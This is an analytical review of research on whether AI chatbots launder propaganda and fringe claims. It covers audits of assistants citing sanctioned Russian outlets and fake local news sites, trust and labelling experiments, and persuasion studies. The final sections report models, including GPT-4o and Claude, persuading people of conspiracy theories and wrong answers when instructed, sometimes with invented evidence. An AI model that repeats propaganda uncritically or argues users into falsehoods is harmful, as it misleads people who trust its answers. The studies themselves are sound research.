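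Many answers can contain a bad link even when few links are bad. If each answer has ten links and 8% of all links lead to outlets on a list, the chance that an answer contains at least one of those links is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%, assuming the links are independent. This helps reconcile FDD's result with *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, which found that most cited sources were highly credible. The study compared GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat on 100 claims across five topics prone to misinformation. Perplexity's sources were the most credible, while GPT-4o cited more unreliable ones on sensitive topics.

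In July 2026 Demos published *GEO for Geopolitics*, which examined both what an answer did with a claim and what it told the reader about the source. The test used material from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, the sanctioned Russian operation, which poses as a human rights organisation. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it in 2021. Nilsson-Julien, in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, describes the method. The researchers took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles and wrote questions about them in English, French and German for five models, one each from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral. Miller, who led the research, puts the total at 3,000 answers. They fell into three groups:

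- 16.6% served the operation's aims, either by endorsing its claims, by repeating them uncritically or by presenting its reporting as a legitimate part of the debate.
- 30.9% discussed the subject without telling the reader that the source was under sanctions or illegitimate.
- About 52% rejected or debunked the claim in some way.

Miller called the claims "lurid". One was that Ukraine turns dead soldiers into meat products. When asked about allegations that processed human meat was going to front-line warehouses and shops, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini cited one of the foundation's articles as evidence. Mistral Small 3.2 supported a story about President Zelensky's supposed cryptocurrency mining and credited a months-long investigation by the foundation. In that case the reader saw the source's name, but the name hid what the foundation really was. Of the figures here, the 30.9% therefore comes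 closest to measuring laundering, or how often a source's true character is hidden, though some answers in that group may not have repeated a falsehood.

The companies objected mainly to the choice of models. OpenAI said it had retired the model tested, which had been available only through its API for developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral distinguished the raw model from its finished product, Vibe Work, which adds reasoning and scans the context of a request. A source familiar with Anthropic pointed to its enforcement systems and its team for detecting influence operations. Google and xAI did not reply before publication. The objection is fair. Miller calls the five models "frontier", but GPT-4.1 Mini and Mistral Small 3.2 are small and cheap, and the Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was the same one researchers had tested in April 2025.

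Tests through developer access can evidently understate the problem as well as exaggerate it, so the finished products would not necessarily have done better. When FDD repeated part of its own test through developer access, it got fewer state-aligned sources than in the chat interfaces. Al Jazeera appeared for 45% of questions about Gaza instead of 70%, and Pravda was cited at roughly a fifth of the rate in the chat interfaces. Siskind had no definite explanation for the difference.

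| Audit | Date | What the team tested | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | March 2025 (published) | 10 chatbots, 15 Pravda claims | Repeats the claim | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | April 2025 | 4 chatbots, 13 questions, 416 answers | Supports the claim / cites Pravda | 5% / 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas | July 2025 | 4 chatbots, 300 questions in five languages | Cites a Russian state source | 18% |
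| NewsGuard | August 2025 | 10 chatbots, false news stories | Repeats the claim | 35% |
| Siskind | October–November 2025 | 3 chatbots, about 180 questions on three conflicts | Cites a state-aligned outlet | 57% |
| Miller | July 2026 (published) | 5 models, 50 claims, 3,000 answers | Serves the operation / omits the source's status | 16.6% / 30.9% |
| NPR | July 2026 | 6 chatbots, 30 questions | Fails to debunk clearly | About 25% |

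### Why the rates differ

The imaginary answer from 1986 gave the scientific view of where AIDS came from, then added that "some researchers" suspected a laboratory. If it had also linked to the Soviet weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta*, it could have raised the failure rate in three of these audits and lowered it in the fourth. The coders in the April 2025 study would have passed it, because it doesn't confirm the false claim. NPR would probably have called it muddled, since it starts well but never examines where the laboratory story came from. Demos would have had grounds to say that it served the operation by treating propaganda as part of a legitimate debate. FDD would have counted the link regardless of the wording around it.

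The questions also differ in how strongly they encourage a false answer. NewsGuard uses a neutral phrasing, a leading one that treats a falsehood as fact, and one from a user who wants propaganda. An assistant that complies with the propaganda request doesn't mislead the user. The user may go on to mislead others, but that is a different problem from lending neutral authority to a false claim when someone asks in good faith. The neutral and leading questions matter most for that second problem, and a single average over all three phrasings hides their results.

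Other differences are harder to correct for. NPR and FDD asked only in English, although Waight and colleagues' work suggests that answers can vary by language. Answers also change between runs. In the April 2025 study, Gemini's repeated answers to the same question disagreed on whether they supported the false claim about 17% of the time, compared with 3% or 4% for the other chatbots. Since no two of these audits used the same products, questions and coding, the fall from 33% in March 2025 to about 25% in July 2026 isn't evidence that assistants improved.

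### Beyond foreign propaganda

Most of these audits concern Russia, China or Iran, whose campaigns think tanks already track. Domestic political operators have the same incentives. Shortly before the US midterm elections, Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported for NPR that ChatGPT was using sites of unknown origin that targeted important House races. Bot Mutiny's summary of the investigation, *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026), reports that the digital security firm VisionHeight had identified 37 linked sites, all set up on 15 September. Ten posed as local news outlets, and each of these promoted a single Democrat. The "Kalamazoo Beacon" had published 16 stories, all about the candidate Sean McCann.

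NPR asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search 37 questions on 22 and 23 October. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, about half. When asked which candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability, it listed McCann first, said he had the most detailed published plan and linked to the Beacon. Gemini cited none of the sites, though it declined to answer seven questions. None of the sites appeared on the first page of Google's results or in an AI Overview. Google had acted against at least one of them after it ranked highly in early October.

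The sites meet the definition of a low-credibility source because they hid who controlled them, although their claims weren't necessarily false and many pages linked to real congressional voting records. ChatGPT passed on their promotion under a local newspaper's name little more than five weeks after the sites went up. NPR ran each question only once, but after OpenAI replied to its findings, NPR repeated one query five times and the Beacon appeared every time. Since the products received the same questions on the same two days, the gap between half of the answers and none suggests that a company's choices about search and spam filtering strongly affect how often such sites appear.

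Assistants also repeat rumours with no obvious political sponsor. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about AI-generated images, wars and supposed royal quarrels. Multiple models gave it misinformation both before and after it had published articles correcting the claims.

A larger group of political audits covers plain mistakes. The consultancy Dewey Square Group put voters' questions to seven AI products in October 2026, and 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information on these questions about one time in three, although it had the lowest of the rates that Oppenheimer reported from NewsGuard's 2025 test.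 Resisting a false story and keeping up with registration deadlines seem to be separate abilities. A wrong deadline may do more harm than a repeated rumour, but it isn't laundering unless it came from a fringe source.

### What do people actually ask?

All of these rates describe what happens once someone asks about a fringe claim, not how likely anyone is to ask. Suppose a product answers 100 million questions a day and fails on a quarter of those that touch on a fringe claim. It would give 250 bad answers a day if one question in 100,000 touched on a fringe claim, and 25,000 if one in 1,000 did.

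*LLMs grooming or data voids?* concludes that users are unlikely to meet Kremlin disinformation under normal conditions, because they would have to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered topic and the assistant's safeguards would then have to fail. This is reasonable for users as a whole and supports Google's objection, but it is less reassuring about people who have already heard the rumour. Someone who has just watched a video about a dead Danish instructor in Ukraine is likely to ask about the instructor by name, perhaps in words that assume he existed. The auditors' odd, leading questions may be typical of these people, whose beliefs depend most on the answer. The number of such people can also jump within hours, as it may have done after the fake video about James Talarico.

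*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that about half of American adults use AI chatbots and about 42% of those users search for information with them. These survey figures give only a rough idea of the potential audience for fringe claims. To learn how many searches involve such claims, researchers need records of real conversations. The April 2025 study called on AI companies to release aggregated data for this purpose. Some logs are already available, including the roughly 14,000 conversations that Strauss and colleagues used to study citations. Researchers could search logs like these for known false claims, see how users phrased their questions and check the answers. If one conversation in 1,000 mentioned such a claim, the 14,000 conversations would contain about 14 examples, enough for a first estimate of how common the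 questions are but too few to compare products.

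## Do people read AI answers as neutral?

Readers often see no bias in an AI answer, but in most experiments they don't rate AI as more objective than a human expert or an ordinary search result. These results fit poorly with the machine heuristic, a popular explanation of how assistants could make fringe claims seem credible. According to this explanation, people assume that machines are more objective than humans because machines have no emotions, interests or side to take. If most readers reasoned this way, a claim would gain credibility simply by coming from a machine.

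In *Machine Heuristic*, Sundar and Kim (2019) tested a version of this idea that concerned security rather than truth. They asked 160 people to book a flight through an online chat agent that appeared to be either a person or a machine. When the agent requested credit card details, people were more willing to give them to the machine. Penn State's account of the experiment, *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*, adds that this preference was much stronger among people who believed in the heuristic, and absent among those who didn't. The theory therefore requires that a person hold the belief and that something on the screen bring it to mind. One suggested reason for the preference is that machines don't gossip, which is a good reason to trust one with a card number but gives little support to its account of a war.

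*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) argues that an assistant's answers could seem neutral because they have an encyclopaedic tone, frequently refer to "studies" and are often presented as summaries of existing perspectives. The paper doesn't test this, but some users do describe AI as neutral without being asked. One participant in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) praised an AI for "helpful guidance free from bias".

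A simpler explanation is that an answer without a byline gives readers nobody to suspect of bias, whatever they believe about machines. If readers are using the machine heuristic, telling them that AI wrote a text should make it seem more objective. If the missing byline is the cause, any unsigned text should seem more objective, and an AI label should add little.

Testing this is hard because researchers often combine four judgements that a reader can make separately. A reader may think that a source is unbiased, that its information is accurate, that it is trustworthy enough to rely on, or that its answer is worth acting on, by sharing the claim, following the advice or changing their mind. For example, a football fan can think a club's website is biased but accurate about the score, and someone in a hurry may act on an answer they only half trust.

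### Comparisons with journalists, scientists and nurses

In *Normalizing AI*, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) showed 233 people an accurate or inaccurate short tweet from the profile of either a human journalist or an AI news bot. People who believed more strongly in the machine heuristic rated the source as more credible, more objective and less biased. Whether the profile belonged to a human or a bot had no significant effect overall. In an unplanned follow-up analysis, ratings of the two differed only among strong believers in the heuristic.

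That last result resembles Sundar and Kim's, but the main one suggests that belief in the heuristic may partly reflect a general tendency to trust sources. The experiment was also small, with about 117 people per profile. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.37 standard deviations and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

In February 2024, researchers in Germany tested the theory more directly by showing 1,059 people the same accurate advice about nanoparticles in sunscreen, attributed either to a chatbot called "ChatAI" or to a scientist, "Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt". Participants rated the scientist as more objective, the opposite of what the researchers expected. This difference statistically accounted for most of the scientist's lead in trustworthiness and all of the lead in credibility. For both sources, participants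 also rated the information as more objective when it appeared gradually as a conversation, with typing indicators, than when it appeared on a static page. The chat format may therefore help an assistant look objective for reasons unrelated to its being a machine.

*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) reports a July 2025 study that showed 1,502 American adults advice from a licensed nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. The scenarios concerned cholesterol, chest pain and egg freezing, and some participants saw a version of the egg-freezing advice that leaned conservative or liberal. The researchers expected people to see less political bias in the AI's advice than in the nurse's, but found no significant difference. The median answer was that the advice had no political bias, even when the researchers had slanted it. People apparently assumed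 that health advice was neutral whoever gave it, so AI could hardly seem more neutral than the nurse.

The table sorts the results of these three experiments by the four judgements. Where it gives two scores, the AI's comes first.

| Comparison | Unbiased | Accurate or credible | Trustworthy | Worth acting on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News bot and journalist | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference | Not measured |
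| ChatAI and scientist | Scientist rated higher | 4.96 and 5.38 out of 7 | 5.11 and 5.64 out of 7 | Not measured |
| ChatGPT and nurse | No significant difference | 3.21 and 3.53 out of 5 | 4.81 and 5.39 out of 7 | 3.22 and 3.36 out of 4 |

People rated the nurse above ChatGPT by 10% of the scale's range on trustworthiness, 8% on credibility and only 5% on whether the patient should take the advice. People who trust an AI less than a nurse may still follow its advice nearly as readily, at least when the patient is fictional. The content of the advice mattered about as much as its source. Advice that matched common sense scored 3.46 for credibility, while accurate but counterintuitive advice scored 3.12.

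These experiments are evidence against the machine heuristic as a general rule, but they are less informative about laundering, because scientists and nurses are among the most trusted sources. An assistant can be less believable than a scientist and still launder a story from the Pravda network, as long as it is more believable than a Pravda site.

People do see a slant in answers to openly political questions when asked to look for one. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 Americans rate answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. According to Stanford GSB, Hall's business school, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Instructing the models to be more neutral reduced the slant people saw, so readers were responding to the wording of the answers, not only to the fact that a machine wrote them.

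### The same text with and without an AI label

The largest experiment on trust in AI search, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), showed every group of participants the same answers, word for word. In January 2024 Li and Aral collected Google's AI-written answers to nine queries on subjects such as gun control, inflation and adult vaccines. That March and April they showed the answers to 4,927 American adults, randomly divided into six groups of about 800. One group saw the answers as AI search results, without links. Another saw them laid out like the boxed extracts that Google places above its ordinary results, and was falsely told that AI hadn't written them. The other four groups each saw the AI version with one addition: reference links, coloured highlighting of certain and uncertain statements, the percentage of users who had found the answer helpful, or an explanation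 of how AI search works.

Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 on whether it was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. Li and Aral reversed the score for bias and averaged the five ratings into a measure of trust. The AI label lowered it by 0.043 points. They report this as a significant loss of trust, but it is less than 1% of the scale's range, and the result failed one of their own checks. When they reshuffled the groups at random 500 times, about 27% of the reshuffles produced a difference at least that large. The original analysis had not adjusted for each person contributing nine of the 44,343 ratings, which probably made the result look more certain than it was.

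The label had a clearer effect on people's willingness to share the answer with a friend, which was 0.141 points lower for the AI version. This difference did pass the check. People may hesitate to share something from an AI even if they believe it.

Both versions were unsigned, and labeling one of them as AI had almost no effect on trust. This fits the missing-byline explanation better than the machine heuristic. But Li and Aral didn't compare unsigned text with text from a named outlet, so they didn't test whether removing a byline increases trust.

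The result also can't settle the question of neutrality, because it averages the five ratings. If the AI label made an answer seem less biased but also less accurate, the two changes could cancel out. Participants seem to have seen these as different qualities. A single underlying factor explained 83% to 90% of the variation in ratings of accuracy, depending on the query, but only 17% to 32% of the variation in ratings of bias. Part of that gap may come from the wording, because "biased" was the only negative item and careless respondents could have answered it the wrong way round.

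Adding reference links raised trust by 0.091 points and willingness to share by 0.121. For seven of the queries, Li and Aral also prepared a version in which one link was broken or irrelevant, and people trusted these answers just as much. They probably didn't notice, since participants who saw links made only about one extra click for every three pages, and few of them can have opened the faulty ones. The links seem to have reassured people who never followed them.

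Highlighting had the opposite effect, lowering trust by 0.157 points and willingness to share by 0.179. Green marked statements for which Google had found similar content elsewhere, and orange marked those with conflicting evidence or none. Trust was 0.338 points lower for answers with only orange highlighting than for answers with both colours. Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low. This goes too far, because nobody in the experiment saw an answer with only green highlighting. Among the remaining additions, showing a low percentage of satisfied users reduced trust compared with showing a high one, and explaining how AI search works made no difference on average.

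### Does seeming neutral make AI more persuasive?

Some researchers have inferred whether people see AI as neutral from how they respond to its verdicts, instead of asking them directly. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, had 1,000 people rate 21 political headlines. Some participants saw a ChatGPT verdict beside each headline, such as "accurate" or "inaccurate". Others saw a label from GroundNews, which classifies news by political leaning. ChatGPT's verdicts had fairly similar effects on liberals, moderates and conservatives, while the GroundNews labels were much less effective on conservatives. Hoq and colleagues suggest that people saw ChatGPT as more neutral.

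The paper's title overstates its findings. GroundNews raised perceived accuracy slightly more than ChatGPT did, and ChatGPT ranked first only on willingness to share. The two also gave people different information. ChatGPT judged whether a headline was accurate, while GroundNews labeled its political leaning, which can prompt readers to take sides but doesn't tell them whether to believe the headline. The contrast between liberals and conservatives may therefore have little to do with AI. To isolate the effect of the source, the researchers would have needed to attribute the same verdict to ChatGPT for some participants and to a human institution for others.

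DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, took a better approach, which was to attack the neutrality and see how much influence disappeared. Their participants were 2,144 Americans who held a popular misconception about economics, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each discussed it with ChatGPT for three rounds in December 2025 or January 2026. The researchers had instructed ChatGPT to argue for the consensus among economists without inventing evidence. Before the conversation, participants saw one of four things:

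- nothing;
- a general notice that AI systems can be biased, despite efforts to balance them;
- a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned against the participant's own party;
- the same warning, plus details of political donations and remarks by Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party.

Agreement with the misconception, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 1.20 points among people who saw no warning and by 0.86 among those who saw the strongest one, so that warning reduced ChatGPT's effect by 28%. The version without Altman reduced it by 23%. With no warning, 34.4% of people dropped the misconception altogether, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strongest warning. The general notice made no detectable difference.

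Perceived neutrality seems to contribute to an assistant's influence, but nearly three-quarters of the effect remained after participants were warned that the assistant was biased. The loss may have been larger among people who took in the warning, since 20% to 24% of participants later misremembered what bias, if any, the researchers had mentioned. The experiment doesn't show that people give machines more credit than humans, because a human expert would probably also lose influence if people learned that the expert favoured the other party.

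In the transcripts, people who saw the strongest version of the warning wrote and argued more, rather than tuning out or dismissing the chatbot. This suggests that the warning worked by giving them a reason to defend a view they already held.

Warnings do less when people would have to give something up to heed them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about a real personal conflict, after instructing the chatbot to take the person's side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. The banner lowered ratings of the chatbot's objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and reduced trust, but it did not reliably make people less sure they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship.

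Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that how people perceive an assistant and how much it influences them can change separately. Their figures support this only weakly. The banner's estimated effect on how strongly people felt they were in the right was 0.08 standard deviations, nearly as large as its effect on perceived objectivity. Only the effect on perceived objectivity was statistically significant, but the two estimates are too close to show a real difference. A safer conclusion is that the banner had small effects on everything they measured.

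The German researchers got a similar result with a milder disclaimer in October 2023. They told half of 508 participants that the quality of a chatbot's data sources was uncertain. The disclaimer didn't significantly change ratings of trustworthiness or credibility, and its effect on perceived objectivity was smaller than the minimum the researchers had set in advance as meaningful. More than half of the participants failed a memory check on what they had read about the sources.

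Only the warnings about an opposing party clearly reduced an AI's influence, and they let people keep a belief they already had. If the same holds for fringe claims, a general notice that AI can make mistakes will do little to reduce its influence on someone who hopes a claim is true.

### Who trusts AI answers, and is that changing?

Surveys of trust in chatbots give very different results. Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK*. Of these, 63% at least somewhat trusted the accuracy of chatbots' information on elections, and 71% on public services. Chatbots ranked below experts and online search on every topic, but above newspapers, television and social media. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* (2026) surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets and found much less trust. Press Gazette reports that a fifth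 of people worldwide said they trusted chatbots' answers, compared with 37% who trusted the news in general. In Britain, 6% trusted chatbots' answers.

The surveys asked different questions, which probably explains much of the gap. The Reuters Institute asked about chatbots in a survey about news, while Enock and Margetts asked about particular topics and counted everyone who answered "somewhat" or higher. Only 16% trusted chatbots "very much" on elections. Enock and Margetts also drew their sample from Prolific, a website where people sign up to take paid surveys, and 93% of the sample had used a chatbot. A 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC found that 58% of the British public had. People who use chatbots trust them more, so Enock and Margetts's figures are probably too high for Britain as a whole.

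Regular use was by far the strongest predictor of trust in their survey. The odds that a weekly user trusted chatbots were 3.3 to 4.5 times the odds for everyone else, depending on the topic. If 40% of the others trusted chatbots, odds four times as high would mean about 73% of weekly users did. Frequent users also gave AI higher ratings in Li and Aral's experiment and in the first German one. Worldwide, 44% of active users trust AI-generated news, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*.

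Other differences between groups are smaller, and some don't hold across studies:

- **Education and work.** In Li and Aral's experiment, people with college degrees and people who had worked in technology trusted AI answers more. Reference links had a bigger effect on people without those backgrounds.
- **Age.** Older people in Britain were somewhat more likely to trust chatbots on elections, law and health, although younger people use them more.
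- **Politics.** American Republicans trusted AI search more than Democrats did in early 2024, and right-leaning Britons were slightly more trusting on some topics. But among the people who saw no warning in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT biased against their party.
- **Distrust of doctors.** Americans who were sceptical of medicine rated the "AI nurse" as more competent than other people did, and the human nurse as less trustworthy. Both correlations were weak, and ChatGPT got no such benefit.

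The political results concern different products at different times, but they show why researchers need to ask about bias and trust separately. A Republican could well believe that an assistant leans left and still trust it on most subjects. The finding about medicine matters for laundering because people who distrust doctors may be especially receptive to fringe health claims. Landrum and colleagues suggest that an AI may appeal to such people because it doesn't belong to the medical profession. That doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT doesn't belong to the profession either and didn't benefit.

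The share of people who get news from chatbots every week rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026, when it was 16% among those under 35. Whether trust will grow with use depends on why users are more trusting. Using an assistant may build trust, or people who already trust assistants may be more likely to use them. Some people may also be more trusting of everything. Landrum and colleagues found some support for this, since participants with more AI experience rated all the sources higher, including the human nurse. All of these studies measured trust at a single point in time, so none compared the same people's trust before and after they started using chatbots.

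Jung and colleagues propose that as AI becomes ordinary, people may still notice that a machine wrote something but stop treating that as a reason to believe it more or less. They call this the "evanishing effect". A single experiment can't establish such a trend, but if they are right, readers will judge an answer mainly by its wording and by what they already believe.

Even people who distrust chatbots read AI answers in search results. Li and Aral ran 11,372 real search queries through Google in late 2024, and 42% of the searches from the United States returned an AI Overview.

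## Does an assistant make a fringe claim more believable than its original source does?

Nobody appears to have tested this directly, although the charge that assistants launder fringe claims depends on it. Researchers have shown that AI answers can shift people's beliefs towards both false and true claims, but they haven't compared an answer with the fringe site where a claim began. The closest experiments suggest that the content of an answer matters more than whether an assistant wrote it. An assistant could still make a claim more believable by leaving out the name of a source that readers distrust.

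### The missing experiment

Researchers could test this directly by showing the same false claim to three randomly assigned groups. One would read it on the fringe site, another in an assistant's answer that names the site, and a third in an assistant's answer that gives no source. Everyone would then rate how likely the claim is to be true, and the researchers would tell them it was false before they left.

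An example with invented figures shows what the test could separate. People read the story that the US Army made the AIDS virus, then rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. The average is 20 among those who read it in *Literaturnaya Gazeta*, 24 among those whose assistant credits the Soviet weekly, and 35 among those whose assistant credits only "some researchers". The credibility gain without a named source would be 15 points, with 4 coming from the assistant's presentation and 11 from the missing name. Making assistants name their sources would then remove most of the gain. It would remove much less if the presentation accounted for 11 points and the missing name for 4.

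Assistants also rewrite what they find, and a clearer version of a story may be more convincing no matter who publishes it. Researchers could control for this by adding a fourth group that reads the assistant's exact wording on the fringe site.

An assistant could even make a claim less believable. Someone who trusts a pro-Kremlin site may believe a story more there than in an answer from an American chatbot. The laundering theory is about readers who would have doubted the original source, so the researchers would need to know how much each participant trusts that source.

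### The nearest comparisons

Behm‐Morawitz, Warner and Riles ran the closest experiment, with 551 American adults seeking clarification on a politicised issue. The clarification came as a news article, an AI summary in Google's results or a response from ChatGPT. People found the AI sources more credible than the human-written article. But the message seems to have been a correction, and a news article isn't a fringe site, so the experiment is better evidence about fighting misinformation than about making fringe claims believable. The AI's advantage was also weaker among people who saw it as less human-like, which is the reverse of what we would expect if people trusted AI because they think machines are more objective than humans (the "machine heuristic").

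In the German sunscreen experiment, by contrast, people rated a scientist above a chatbot. The two results are compatible if people rank AI below experts but above the news, as Enock and Margetts found in Britain. Most people would presumably rank a fringe site below ordinary news, so a fringe claim could plausibly seem more believable coming from an assistant. But this is an inference from separate studies of different messages, and it can't replace a direct comparison.

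AI search summaries probably reach more people than chat assistants do. About 60% of Americans report reading them, while about 10% get news from chatbots, according to ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of these summaries by showing 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Everyone assigned to a topic saw the same 12 results: four stressing benefits, four stressing harms and four neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary of those results, written by GPT-4o under instructions to cover only the benefits or only the harms.

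The summaries shifted attitudes in the direction they favoured by 0.38 to 0.40 points on a six-point scale, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. Summaries of harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, while summaries of benefits had no significant effect on either. The benefit summaries influenced attitudes more among people who knew less about the topic. If the same is true of fringe claims, summaries would influence readers most when a story is new to them.

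The summaries contained only what was already on the page, so their effect must have come from selection, emphasis or repetition. A one-sided paragraph by a journalist could have worked just as well, but no group saw one, so the effect may have had nothing to do with AI. Xu and colleagues also gave every result a fictitious address, such as factcenter.com, to keep the reputation of real outlets from affecting the findings. This was sensible for their purpose, but it removed differences in source reputation, which a test of laundering has to include.

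Such a test would probably be cheap. The researchers calculated that 400 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, and they paid each participant $1. At that rate, three groups of that size would cost about $1,200 in participant payments.

Two further experiments used false claims. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes one by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, in which 477 people tried a supposed health assistant that gave them wrong information, including the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. An assistant's manner can therefore make a false claim more believable, but the experiment compared two styles of chatbot, not a chatbot with a website.

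The other experiment tested the effect of labelling content as AI-generated. The Debrief, a news site, reports that 433 people rated health posts written by GPT-4, some of which carried a notice that AI had generated them. The notice made accurate posts less credible but often made false ones more credible. A British experiment found the effect stated in its title, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025). One possible explanation for the mixed result in the GPT-4 experiment is that the notice made people less sure of their own judgement, so they gave every post a more middling score. False posts would then gain credibility even if people had little trust in AI.

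### Message or messenger?

A competing explanation is that AI persuades through what it writes, and that being an AI adds little. The best evidence comes from experiments that keep the writer the same and change only the label.

*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports an experiment with 955 people who each held a conspiracy belief or another poorly founded belief. They all talked to an AI model that argued against the belief with facts and evidence. The researchers introduced the model to some people as an AI tool and to others as a human expert, and they also varied whether it wrote in a human-like, conversational tone. People became less confident in their beliefs, with no significant differences between the versions. Tone had an effect in Liao and Sundar's experiment but no significant effect in this one, perhaps because these conversations gave people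 much more evidence to judge.

*Artificial Influence?* used a similar method with 1,690 Americans who held at least one false or unsupported belief. Each talked with ChatGPT-4o for up to five rounds, believing it was ChatGPT, an expert on the topic, or another survey respondent who disagreed with them. Overall, 29% switched to the accurate belief. The "expert" reduced certainty significantly more than the "fellow respondent" did, but ChatGPT under its own name did not. People who regarded AI as more objective or knowledgeable were not noticeably easier for it to persuade.

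Goel (2025), one of the study's researchers, suggests in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* that the content may matter more than who seems to deliver it. I would put it more narrowly, because the expert label made a difference. People care who is speaking, but they gave ChatGPT no detectable credit beyond what they gave a stranger. A smaller piece of evidence supports this. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026), people who recognised that AI had written a health dialogue rated its credibility 4.11 on average, compared with 4.18 from those who thought a human had written it.

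The account has limits because "content" here includes more than a set of facts. A conversation can also respond to each person's reasons. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested conversations about the assassination of Charlie Kirk and the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. The conversations lowered belief by about 7 points out of 100 compared with a chat about something irrelevant, and by about 6 points compared with a static list of information. A search summary would lack most of that benefit because it can't respond to a reader's reasons.

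More importantly for laundering, the label experiments used corrections of false beliefs, and none of the labels named a disreputable source. *Artificial Influence?* is evidence that ChatGPT's name doesn't carry much authority, but it can't show whether a claim becomes more believable when a name like Pravda is removed. It compared ChatGPT with a fellow survey respondent, who is a stranger and not a known propagandist.

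### When the message is false

If a model persuades people mainly through the content of what it says, it should be able to persuade them of falsehoods too. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, which reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100 and discussed it with a model instructed to argue either for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were rated false when checked.

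| Model | Rise when arguing for | Fall when arguing against | Rise divided by fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 1.1 |

GPT-5.2 was the exception. When told to argue for the theories, it usually argued against them, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

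People had little sense of when a model was misleading them. In the first experiment, they rated the model's bias almost the same whether it had argued for the conspiracy (0.14 on a scale from −2 to 2) or against it (0.19). They also thought it gave stronger arguments and more new information when it argued for the conspiracy. One participant's belief that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10 after a second conversation corrected that evidence.

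The conversations could persuade people without outright lies. In the first two experiments, which used GPT-4o without an accuracy instruction, even the most accurate quarter of conversations in favour of a conspiracy raised belief by about 11 points. A model can mislead with true statements by picking suggestive ones and leaving out context. An answer that attributes the laboratory theory of AIDS to "some researchers" does this on a small scale.

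In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people answer quiz questions with money at stake. Some worked alone, and others chatted about each question with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the right answer about half the time and for the wrong one otherwise. People who worked alone got 70.2% right. Those who chatted with Claude got 82.4% right when it argued for the right answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one.

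Scores of 70% have more room to fall than to rise, which makes deception look stronger on those figures. By my calculation, Claude's honest arguments eliminated 41% of the errors that people made alone, while its dishonest ones eliminated 22% of the correct answers. Another model, DeepSeek v3, showed the same pattern in a second study. Its honest arguments raised scores by 8.3 points, eliminating 34% of the errors, and its dishonest ones lowered them by 17.5 points, eliminating 23% of the correct answers.

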